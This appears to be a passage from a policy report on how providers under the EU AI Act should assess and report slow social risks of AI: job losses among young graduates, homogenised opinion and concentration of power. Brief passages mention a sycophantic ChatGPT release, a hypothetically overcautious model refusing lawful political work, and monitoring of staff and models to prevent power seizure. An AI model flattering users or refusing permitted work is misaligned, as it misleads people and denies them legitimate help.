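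Replies to the first version are mixed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that AI exposure does not appear to explain weakness in the job market for young graduates. The share of recent graduates in jobs that need no degree has risen slightly in three years but is lower than it was for those who graduated after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) measured each degree subject's exposure to AI using the jobs that earlier graduates had taken, so that later reactions to AI could not affect the measure. They then followed new graduates' employment and pay. In the version the US Census Bureau published in September, they report that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates in the most exposed subjects, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. This makes it harder to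 dismiss the payroll result as a quirk of one company's customers, although a slump in technology hiring for other reasons would affect many of the same subjects.

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, gives a broader estimate. As summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), it finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, against 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall of 1.5 million consists mostly of hires that employers never made. The report names higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI, and its estimate assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued. In industries that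 use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8% below its recent average, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed.

European studies have found much less. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported being more productive. But the study ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. Employers had instead reorganised tasks, and some workers had taken up new ones, such as checking AI's output.

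Aldasoro, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, studied more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. To separate AI's effect from the tendency of successful firms to buy it, they used adoption among similar American firms to predict adoption in Europe. AI raised productivity by 4%, and they found no job losses in the short run. In a survey of 5,000 firms discussed by European Central Bank economists Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), firms that used AI created and cut jobs at about the same rate as firms that did not, and intensive users were about 4% more likely to hire, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). The Brussels Times' *AI not replacing EU workers on a massive scale yet, says ECB* (2026) adds that firms using AI mainly to cut labour costs hired less and dismissed more.

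These results conflict less than they seem to. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of all employees, a 19% shortfall among them lowers total employment by less than 0.4%, which a study of averages could easily miss. Comparisons between firms also miss jobs that disappear at a competitor. These limitations do not fully explain the Danish result, which held for early-career jobs too, but the Danish data stop in late 2024, when models were far weaker. Denmark also spends unusually heavily on retraining, so it might be adapting well rather than facing little disruption.

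There is good evidence that entry-level hiring has fallen in American occupations exposed to AI, but AI's share of the fall is uncertain, and nobody has yet shown that AI has caused a similar fall across Europe. The American response is slow by any reasonable standard. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their warning in August 2025. Fifteen months later, according to Irwin and Brown, the former presidential adviser Gene Sperling was still proposing that the government use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services.

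### Education

Schools can change rules quickly, as New York City's public schools did when they blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the ban that May. Changing how pupils learn takes longer, and an experiment in Turkish high schools suggests why this delay matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand pupils maths practice with an ordinary chatbot, a version designed to give hints, or neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, its users did 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. The version with hints largely avoided this loss. Access to a model can therefore do harm that a teacher or product designer knows how to prevent, so the relevant measure of lag is how long schools take to adopt the better design.

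Students also adapt by choosing what to study. A Goldman Sachs analysis of more than 180 degree subjects, reported by Fortune (2026), notes that these choices have usually taken a few years to adjust, because students first have to see how graduates fare and cannot easily switch subjects later. The adjustment may be faster this time because AI is so prominent in the news. But the Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* did not find students avoiding degrees exposed to AI. One possible explanation in the paper is that AI's effect on jobs is still too unclear for students to know what to study instead. The content of courses may also change, in which case students who stay in exposed subjects are not necessarily adapting too slowly.

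A degree takes three or four years. If the shortfall among young workers keeps growing by 4 percentage points a year, it will exceed 30% by the time a student who chooses an affected subject today graduates. But if demand recovers, a student who avoids that subject now will have made a serious mistake. An assessor can't yet call either choice adequate.

### Mental health and dependence

Maham and Küspert included the case of a Belgian man who reportedly killed himself after six weeks of intensive conversation with a chatbot. A single case cannot show how common such harm is or whether the chatbot caused it. More than two years later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that the same percentage showed signs of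 heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. At that rate, each group would number 60,000 among the example model's 40 million users if all of them used it weekly.

OpenAI's figures do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, because people in distress may turn to a chatbot for help. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), a four-week experiment with 981 people, those who used a chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Heinz and colleagues (2025) found evidence of benefit in a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers built and supervised. Depression eased much more among its users than among people on a waiting list.

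In this area the provider often controls the fastest response. OpenAI released its overly flattering version of ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and started to withdraw it three days later. It could act that quickly because users noticed the change at once. Dependence that builds up over months produces no such signal, and therapists or relatives may see it only one patient at a time. Most of the lag is therefore likely to be the time it takes to notice the problem, so the provider has good reason to survey a fixed group of users repeatedly instead of waiting for complaints.

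### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of a profession that AI has changed within months. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four.

Mathematicians had adapted well in one respect. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Human referees could not have read it in a lifetime. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Lean's community certified it the next day. This was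 possible because mathematicians had spent years building the tools before they needed them.

Careers have not adapted nearly as well. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 5 or 6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain such a clear majority. These are expectations, though, and nobody yet knows how many respondents will leave. The survey may also understate current pessimism, because almost all the responses came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results.

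A doctorate takes several years, and a student who started in 2024 may have built a thesis around a problem that a model has since solved. Universities could respond by changing what they reward, but mathematicians disagree about what that should be. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), by Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, accepts that AI can solve major problems but argues that companies harm the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for understanding. If this is right, a department should value people who can explain and connect results, even when other people or AI found them first.

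Appointment committees have usually relied on authorship to judge candidates. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Until the profession settles on a convention, committees can infer much less about a candidate's ability from a name on a paper.

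Mathematics is a poor guide to what may happen in most other work, because a computer can check its results, its raw material is text, and nobody needs a licence to publish a proof. It is a better guide to fields that share these features, such as parts of software engineering.

### Lawmaking

The EU lengthened its own response time with the Digital Omnibus on AI. The AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force six days before that date, delayed them by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The December 2027 date is 80 months after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

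The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. Several countries had also been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules. Companies would have faced legal duties without knowing how to meet them, which would probably have been hardest for small firms. European Digital Rights, a network of civil-rights groups, saw the Commission's wider package of changes as a rollback of digital protections. Critics also objected that a delay rewards companies and governments that did not prepare, and leaves people exposed in the meantime.

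Both arguments are reasonable, but the critics' argument is stronger for anyone worried that society is adapting too slowly. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts CVs and systems that score exams among the high-risk uses, so the delay affects hiring and education, where young people are already dealing with rapid change. The delay may not leave them worse off if the extra 16 months allow authorities to enforce rules in December 2027 that would have been ignored in August 2026.

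In the same law, lawmakers responded much faster to apps that generate intimate images of people without their consent. They added a ban, which started to apply in December 2026, about four months after the law entered into force. They could move quickly because the harm was specific, the victims were identifiable and the ban needed no new technical standard. None of these conditions holds for a slow decline in entry-level hiring.

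### Is diffusion slow, or are institutions slower?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful applications and the adoption of those applications. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations change. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work, which took decades.

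*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the arguments for slow and rapid adoption of AI. Approval procedures, liability, the effort of reorganising a company and AI's uneven performance all slow adoption. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did better work on tasks within its abilities and substantially worse work on tasks outside them, so a firm has to learn which tasks to use it for. People who expect rapid change reply that competition will force firms to adopt AI, and that adoption is already far faster than it was for electricity.

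Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI could create problems faster than society can solve them. This could happen even if AI diffuses slowly, because an institution that needs ten years to respond will lag behind a change that takes five. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about how fast change happens, but adaptation lag also depends on how fast society responds. Four observations would help distinguish the two views.

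| Observation | If diffusion is slow enough for institutions to keep up | If AI is outrunning institutions | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs of experienced workers in exposed occupations | No gap for many years | A gap opens soon after the one for young workers | No comparable gap in US payroll data |
| Pay and hours where firms adopt AI | Change only after long reorganisation | Change within a year or two | No effect in Denmark two years after ChatGPT |
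| Fields that need licences or carry liability, such as medicine | Change much later than mathematics | Follow mathematics within a few years | Too early to tell |
| Retraining, exam rules and legal protection | Ready before most people need them | Arrive after most of the harm | Late for US graduates and for users of high-risk systems |

The first two rows favour Narayanan and Kapoor on the data so far, while the last favours their critics. Mathematics is also evidence against a general claim that institutions have decades to adapt. It is weaker evidence against their claim about medicine or transport, where mistakes can kill people and regulators move carefully. An assessor should expect different answers for different occupations, and a single rating of "moderate" for adaptation lag across the whole EU would hide most of the useful detail.

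### How much of the lag belongs to one model

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) argues that companies add to society's vulnerability as their products reach more people and expose them to the risks. Reach is a reasonable starting point, but the result depends heavily on what the assessor compares reach with.

In the earlier example of 9,000 claims handlers, if AI caused 60% of the job losses and outsourcing and weak demand caused the rest, AI accounts for 5,400 lost jobs. If insurers gave a fifth of the automated work to the example model, its share of those losses, measured by usage, is 1,080. If nine in ten of those 1,080 jobs would have gone anyway because insurers would have switched to another model, withdrawing the example model would have saved only 108. The provider should report all three figures, because the Act does not settle which comparison to use.

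Timing matters more for a company with the most advanced model. If competitors catch up after four months, its release brings job losses forward by about four months at most. For 5,400 people, that is a loss of up to 21,600 person-months of employment, and whoever has to prepare a response has up to four months less to do it. The example model is well behind the leaders by late 2026, so it probably brings job losses forward by very little.

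A provider has some influence over how soon a ministry finds out that AI is automating work, though these figures don't make it responsible for the four years the ministry needs to open a retraining scheme. Anthropic publishes data on the tasks people give to Claude, which allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to compare occupations where AI replaces work with those where it supports workers. If the example model's provider could see insurers automating claims work and told nobody for a year, it would be responsible for that year of the lag.

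## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable and what to do about it

Suppose the provider of the example model estimates that 600 businesses could not stop using the model, and that the model lowers the standard deviation of opinion across the EU by 0.35%. Under Commitment 4 of the Code of Practice, to decide whether it may release its next version, the provider has to compare such estimates with limits that it has described and justified in its Safety and Security Framework. This is the document in which a signatory explains how it manages systemic risks.

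Samwald and colleagues require the provider to approve this Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Because the notification normally comes before the main training run, the provider should set the limits before it has most of the test results. It may change them later, but must log what it changed and why.

### Tiers, margins and the decision to proceed

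For most risks, a provider sets the limits as tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. Every tier must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. The Framework also describes the protections required at each tier and includes an estimate of when the provider will reach the next one.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an example of a tier for cyber offence. A model reaches the tier if it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to check the identity of anyone using its advanced hacking abilities and monitor for criminal use.

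The provider must also include a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do, models can improve after testing and protections can fail. If earlier tests had understated models' abilities by a quarter, a measured result of six hours should count as eight.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must reduce them and assess them again before going ahead. It may have to restrict the model, withhold it or take it off the market.

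The judgement covers each risk separately and all of them together. Judging them together matters for social risks because they can reinforce one another. Customers who dislike the example model's answers on rent control can normally choose another model, unless they are locked in to this one.

### Criteria for risks that depend on reach

A test score is little help in judging whether a hospital could replace its supplier. Measure 4.1 therefore lets a signatory use other criteria for risks that capability tiers do not suit, except for the four specified risks. All three social risks can qualify, but a deliberate attempt to sway an election would fall under harmful manipulation, which is one of those four and needs capability tiers.

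The exception changes only the form of the limit. The provider still has to justify its criterion, add a safety margin and decide whether to proceed. But the Code requires tiers to be measurable and other criteria only to be "appropriate". A provider could exploit this by adopting a criterion such as "no significant harm to public debate", which no result could clearly fail.

The criteria below are measurable, though the numbers are invented.

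| Risk | Acceptable if | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | At most 10% of business users could not switch within a year, and every essential public service has a tested alternative or a two-year price guarantee | Use the upper end of the 95% interval |
| Ideological homogenisation | When users who have stated no view ask about a disputed policy, at least 90% of answers make a fair case for each main position | Judge by the worst result in any official EU language |
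| Adaptation lag | The provider tells public employment services within three months if the automated share of an occupation's tasks doubles in a year | Count from the first month of the rise |

The criterion for homogenisation limits a cause of converging opinions rather than the convergence itself. A limit on convergence would be almost impossible to enforce, because detecting a 1% fall in the spread of opinion would take about 78,000 people per group. However, the model could meet the criterion while its users' opinions still converged. The criterion for adaptation lag covers only the part of the delay that the provider controls.

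Tiers suit one form of concentration of power, a self-reinforcing research lead, because it depends directly on a capability that the provider can measure. A provider that used the exception for this pathway would have to explain why.

The Code does not specify whether the limit on captive customers should be 10% or 2%. The provider sets the limit, although it profits from a lenient one. Asking the customers what they would tolerate would be a reasonable check.

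### The same risk entry, done badly and done well

A risk entry records the scenario, the evidence and the decision in one place. The two entries below are for the example model and concern concentration of power. All the findings are invented.

| | Done badly | Done well |
|---|---|---|
| **Scenario** | The AI market becomes too concentrated | The provider raises its prices by half, and some of its 12,000 business users cannot switch within a year |
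| **Evidence** | Our market share is about 10%, and the price of AI is falling | The provider ran real tasks from 400 randomly chosen customers on two rival models. Twenty customers could not switch. A separate check of all hospital customers found 40 that could not |
| **Probability** | Low | 15% within two years (range 5–30%), estimated by five outside economists who saw the provider's accounts |
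| **Severity** | Moderate | About 600 captive businesses would pay €15 million more a year. Patients could suffer if the 40 hospitals cut other spending |
| **Uncertainty** | The market is changing fast | Sampling error gives a range of about 390 to 910 businesses. Rival models may change. Sudden withdrawal of the model has its own entry |
| **Criterion** | No significant market power | At most 10% captive at the upper end of the range, and an alternative or price guarantee for every essential service |
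| **Decision** | Acceptable. Continue monitoring | Not yet acceptable. The upper end is 7.6%, but the 40 hospitals have neither protection. Give them the guarantee before releasing the new version |

The bad entry doesn't say what result would have changed the decision. A reviewer can spot this problem by asking for one, even if all the entry's evidence is true. In the good entry, the provider would also have failed the first part of its criterion if about 30 of the 400 customers had been unable to switch.

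The reviewer should also check that the evidence is about the scenario. A 10% market share, for example, does not show whether customers can leave. Nor does a precise number guarantee quality, since a provider could replace "low" with "3.7%" without having any better grounds. Even the good entry would be misleading if the provider had tested only small customers with simple tasks, or had set the 10% limit after seeing the results. The Framework's change log would show whether the limit was set after the results.

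In the good entry, the provider keeps the current version available while it arranges the guarantees, because withdrawal would cut off the hospitals it is trying to protect. Withdrawal is often the safest response when the risk comes from a dangerous capability.

### What experts think works

There is little direct evidence on which mitigations work. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) instead asked experts to rate 27 measures, and 76 of the 303 people they invited took part. The participants specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction or discrimination. They rated each measure against four categories of risk: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias.

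Concentration of power, ideological homogenisation and lagging social adaptation were not among the four, although Uuk's taxonomy of systemic risks, also from 2024, has a category for concentration of power. The category of democratic processes comes closest to homogenisation, but only about 13 of the 76 participants specialised in it.

The table lists the eight measures that stood out. For each measure, it shows the lowest and highest share of experts, across the four categories, who agreed that it would be effective. The last column is a judgement about the three social risks, which the survey did not cover.

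| Measure | Agreement | Likely use against slow social risks |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Small, because gradual change produces no incident |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% | Moderate, because much of the evidence appears later |
| Independent audits of the model | 62–87% | Good for finding political leanings, weaker for measuring their effects |
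| Outside review of the company's testing | 63–83% | Good, because a reviewer can check samples and criteria |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | Good against abuse of power inside a company |
| Governance, such as requiring several people's approval | 59–79% | Good against abuse of power inside a company |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% | Small, because the answers are harmless individually |
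| Risk limits that a third party sets | 51–78% | Good, because the provider would not set its own limit |

At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. These figures are high partly because Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. Industry participants made up only 8% of the sample, against 17% of those invited. Some participants also warned that audits alone might not deal with complex or long-term risks, which are the main difficulty here.

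### Measures against homogenisation

Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations that are appropriate and hold up against attempts to defeat them. It lists eight examples, including filtering training data, changing a model's behaviour, releasing it in stages and giving others tools to reduce the risk. Most target misuse, but the list is illustrative. Some need care when applied to opinions, because filtering out partisan text, for instance, could narrow the range of views a model learns.

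**Published specifications.** Publishing a model specification lets outsiders compare what a provider promised with what its model does. It adds little work, since signatories have to give the AI Office a specification anyway. No study appears to have tested whether publication makes answers fairer or more varied. Competitors may also copy a good specification, which would make their models more alike.

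**Training for even-handedness.** Recent models do fairly well on tests of whether they present both sides of an issue, which suggests that training for even-handedness can reduce slant. But the tests did not compare these models with the same models without the training, so they do not show how much it contributed. The provider would have to test in all 24 official EU languages, because the language of a request can change the answer. The training can also produce false balance on questions that evidence has settled, and removing slant does not by itself prevent homogenisation.

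**A choice of defaults.** A provider could offer several default styles, so that one user gets the case for rent caps first and another gets the case against. In the simple formula from earlier, variety alone does surprisingly little. Suppose each user moves a tenth of the way towards the answer they receive. If everyone gets the same central answer, the standard deviation of users' opinions falls by 10%. If the provider instead hands out answers at random, and they vary as widely as the public's own views, the new standard deviation is:

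√(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.906 of the old one

That is still a fall of 9.4%, because people at either end of the debate will usually get an answer less extreme than their own view. Letting users choose may deepen division instead, but users who are offered a choice still learn that the default is not the only reasonable answer. The provider has to test every option it offers.

**Access for outside researchers.** Giving outside researchers access is probably the best way to find out whether homogenisation is happening, although access does not reduce it. Most of the useful evidence on persuasion and similarity has come from outside the companies. Under the Code, a signatory may not retaliate against independent evaluators who follow its conditions, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. Providing access takes staff and computing power. Studies of real conversations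 also raise privacy problems, and researchers who need continued access may hesitate to criticise the company.

### Measures against concentration of power

**Fair access terms** include price guarantees, notice before a model is withdrawn and equal treatment of competing customers. Their effect on a particular customer is easy to predict. If the provider raised its prices by half, a price guarantee would save the 40 hospitals €1 million a year and cost the provider the same amount. It is unknown whether such terms reduce concentration across the market. A long guarantee could even strengthen the provider's position by giving customers less reason to look elsewhere.

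Helping businesses switch avoids that problem. If the provider published tools that cut a typical business's switching cost from 30,000 to 10,000 euros, the business would recover that cost in under five months after the price rise, instead of 14. A provider has a commercial reason not to do this voluntarily.

**Rules against helping anyone seize power.** Claude's constitution forbids the model to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. A provider can test whether its model refuses such requests, but a refusal is weak evidence that the model would also refuse an insider who can retrain it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore recommends that, once AI can automate most AI research, companies have internal controls that restrict everyone with privileged access, including the chief executive.

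Such controls slow down ordinary work and cost money to maintain. A rule for the model also requires someone to decide what counts as illegitimate. If the model is too cautious, it may refuse to help a lawful election campaign or an opposition movement in a dictatorship. If it follows its developer's judgement, the rule gives the developer more power.

METR notes that letting outsiders use a model's research abilities, even extensively, may reduce the risk from concentration of power. However, it also means more people can use those abilities to build dangerous models.

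### Measures against adaptation lag

Under METR's template, a developer would tell governments, safety organisations and the public about a model's ability to do AI research, so that society can prepare. Developers could also disclose abilities that threaten particular jobs. No published trial appears to have tested whether such disclosure helps institutions respond faster.

In the claims-handler example, 9,000 people wait an average of 39 months for a retraining scheme. Three months' notice could shorten the wait by 8% at most. If they all find comparable work after ten months, the notice saves them no time. Notice is more useful to institutions that can act quickly, such as an exam board that can change its rules before the next exam season. It is easy to give, but it can leak to competitors, and a government that receives it privately could use it to put pressure on the provider.

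**A staged release** could postpone some job losses. Based on usage, the example model accounts for 1,080 lost jobs. If the provider withheld a new version from nine-tenths of insurers for three months, the delay would preserve up to about 2,900 person-months of work. If nine in ten of those jobs would be lost anyway because insurers can use another model, the figure is only about 290.

Staging has a clearer benefit if the provider chooses the first customers at random, because the provider can then run the experiment described earlier on users' opinions. Giving early access to favoured partners instead adds to concentration of power. Either way, the provider loses revenue while it waits.

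### What the companies' frameworks cover

The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories to the full Code and xAI as a signatory to only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not listed.

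OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, deals with severe harm and tracks three areas of capability, none of which is homogenisation or adaptation lag. When OpenAI announced that version, it said it would handle persuasion elsewhere, including through its Model Spec and limits on political campaigning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, addresses the Code directly and names the four specified risks as its key categories.

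Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. Blockport may have confused the framework's definition with the similar definition of catastrophic risk in Californian law. If the report is right, the framework's definition excludes all three social risks, because none of them is a single incident.

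**Anthropic.** Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 covers the four specified risks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (8 July 2026 version) comes closer to addressing concentration of power. One threshold covers AI that can automate research in fields where rapid progress could disrupt "the global balance of power". In AI research, a model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at up to five times the cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress.

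Anthropic's policy has no threshold for homogenisation or lagging social adaptation, and it leaves other social effects to the company's usage rules and research. It recommends controls on chief executives for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow them. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Its *Risk Report*, the first under version 3 of the policy, concentrates on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks".

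Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, sets capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and loss of human control. It sets none for the three social risks, and Google describes its level for manipulation as exploratory. Under this framework, Google treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the levels. A model with a billion users could therefore be judged acceptable no matter how much it narrowed the range of their opinions, although Google has other policies for risks outside the framework.

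Google warns that the theft of a model that speeds up AI research could affect society's ability to adapt to powerful AI. It also recommends less stringent security for models with strong hacking or manipulation abilities, partly because society can develop defences. That assumption is reasonable, but Google's framework doesn't include a test of how quickly society is developing those defences.

These documents show where companies have concentrated their public commitments, but a signatory may still have considered concentration of power in its confidential report to the AI Office. METR's template lists concentration of power among the risks to review and notes that a developer should define tiers for every risk it selects, not only the four specified ones.

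### What one provider cannot fix

Google acknowledges that some safety measures benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic gives this as a reason for separating its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic now argues that if it paused by itself, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace.

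For the three social risks, the limits are plain:

- No model provider can create a second supplier of the machines that print advanced chips, or decide how a government taxes AI profits.
- The example model reaches 9% of Europeans. If similar models reach 80% and influence people equally, fixing this one would remove only about a ninth of the combined effect on opinion.
- A provider can give a ministry early warning, but it cannot open the retraining scheme or stop other companies from automating the same work.

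A provider might conclude that its own contribution is acceptable because withdrawing the model would change little. The AI Office has been cautious about a related argument. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, it discussed clauses that let a company advance its models because competitors are releasing potentially unsafe ones. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

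Anthropic says in its policy that it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. The example model's provider could likewise report both the 0.35% fall in the spread of opinion that its model might cause and the 3% fall that several similar models might cause together. It would apply its acceptance criterion to its own share and tell the AI Office that the combined effect needs a response from someone else.

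Signatories could at least measure the combined effect together. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that, at an earlier meeting, they discussed merging companies' forecasts of future capabilities into a single industry view. They could take a similar approach to homogenisation by asking all their models the same political questions and pooling the answers. Each company would then learn whether its model leans the same way as the others, which it cannot find out by testing only its own.

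## Reporting to the AI Office and being checked by it

The provider of the example model has decided to hold back its new version until 40 hospitals have a price guarantee. The AI Office will learn of this only if the provider reports it or someone else gives the Office a reason to ask. Most supervision therefore starts from what providers report about themselves.

### What a provider files

A signatory to the Code sends the AI Office its Safety and Security Framework within five business days of approving it, and reviews the Framework at least once a year. It also writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, as Commitment 7 requires.

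Measure 7.1 requires the provider to describe how it trained the model, how people use the model and how the model should behave. The description includes the model specification and the system prompt, so an inspector can compare what the provider intended with the answers the model gives on rent control.

Under Measure 7.2, the provider explains why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It also describes how it made the decision to proceed, including whether outsiders had any influence.

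Measure 7.3 covers the results of the risk assessment and the mitigations, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss a political leaning. If a fifth of the example model's answers on rent control were one-sided, twice the share its own criterion allows, five samples would contain no one-sided answer 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 20 would reduce that chance to about 1%.

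The provider attaches reports by independent evaluators or explains why it has none (Measure 7.4). It also describes developments that could change the risks more widely, such as models' reasoning becoming harder for people to read (Measure 7.5).

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market (Measure 7.7). A provider acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it immediately sends an interim version with the reasons for proceeding. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

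Measure 7.6 requires an update whenever the provider has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds. For its most capable models, the provider must also send an update every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, the ways it can be used) have stayed the same. Under that exception, a slowly growing risk could go unreported. In the risk entry for the example model, up to 7.6% of business users were captive, against a limit of 10%. If that share grew by 0.4 percentage points a month, it would reach the limit in six months without any change to the model. The provider can address this by stating in its report that its reasons for proceeding would fail if the 10% limit were crossed, which would make crossing it a clear ground for an update.

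### Can a slow change be a serious incident?

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" which causes one of several listed harms, even if only indirectly. Commitment 9 of the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list and sets a deadline for the first report on each, counted from when the provider learns of the system's involvement.

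| Harm | First report due within | Could one of the three risks cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Rarely. A hospital that suddenly lost the model could usually recover |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Only indirectly, for example if someone stole a model in order to seize power |
| Death | 10 days | Yes, for example if a user killed himself after months of dependence on a chatbot |
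| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Sometimes, if there is an identifiable injury or a specific legal duty |

The first words of the definition exclude most slow changes. A model is working as intended when it gives 40 million people the same answer about rent control, or when it lets an insurer hire fewer claims handlers. A price rise is a business decision and involves no malfunction.

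The best argument for a wider reading relies on fundamental rights, because the obligations that protect them can be breached gradually. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive information, but it is addressed mainly to EU institutions and to member states applying EU law, so an assessor would have to find a more specific duty that someone had broken. No EU law obliges a model provider to keep public opinion varied. Employers must consult workers before collective redundancies, but a report that one insurer had failed to do so would reveal little about the four-year wait for retraining.

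Incident reports can therefore record individual events within a slow change, but not the change itself. To detect the slow change, the AI Office would have to rely on repeated measurements in the Model Reports, such as the share of captive customers, the variety of answers to a fixed set of questions, and surveys of the same users over time. The Code does not require providers to use the same measures, so the AI Office would have to ask for comparable figures.

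### From an alert to a fine

**Alerts.** The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, according to SpringLex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024). An alert that a model meets those conditions could bring in the small model on 100 million phones, even though it is below the compute threshold. An alert about a concrete risk is harder to use for slow social risks, because the panel must give reasons and a general worry about public debate is hardly concrete. The Commission can also act without an alert.

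**Requests for information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. This may be the most useful step for concentration of power, since evidence of lock-in is in contracts, prices and customer records.

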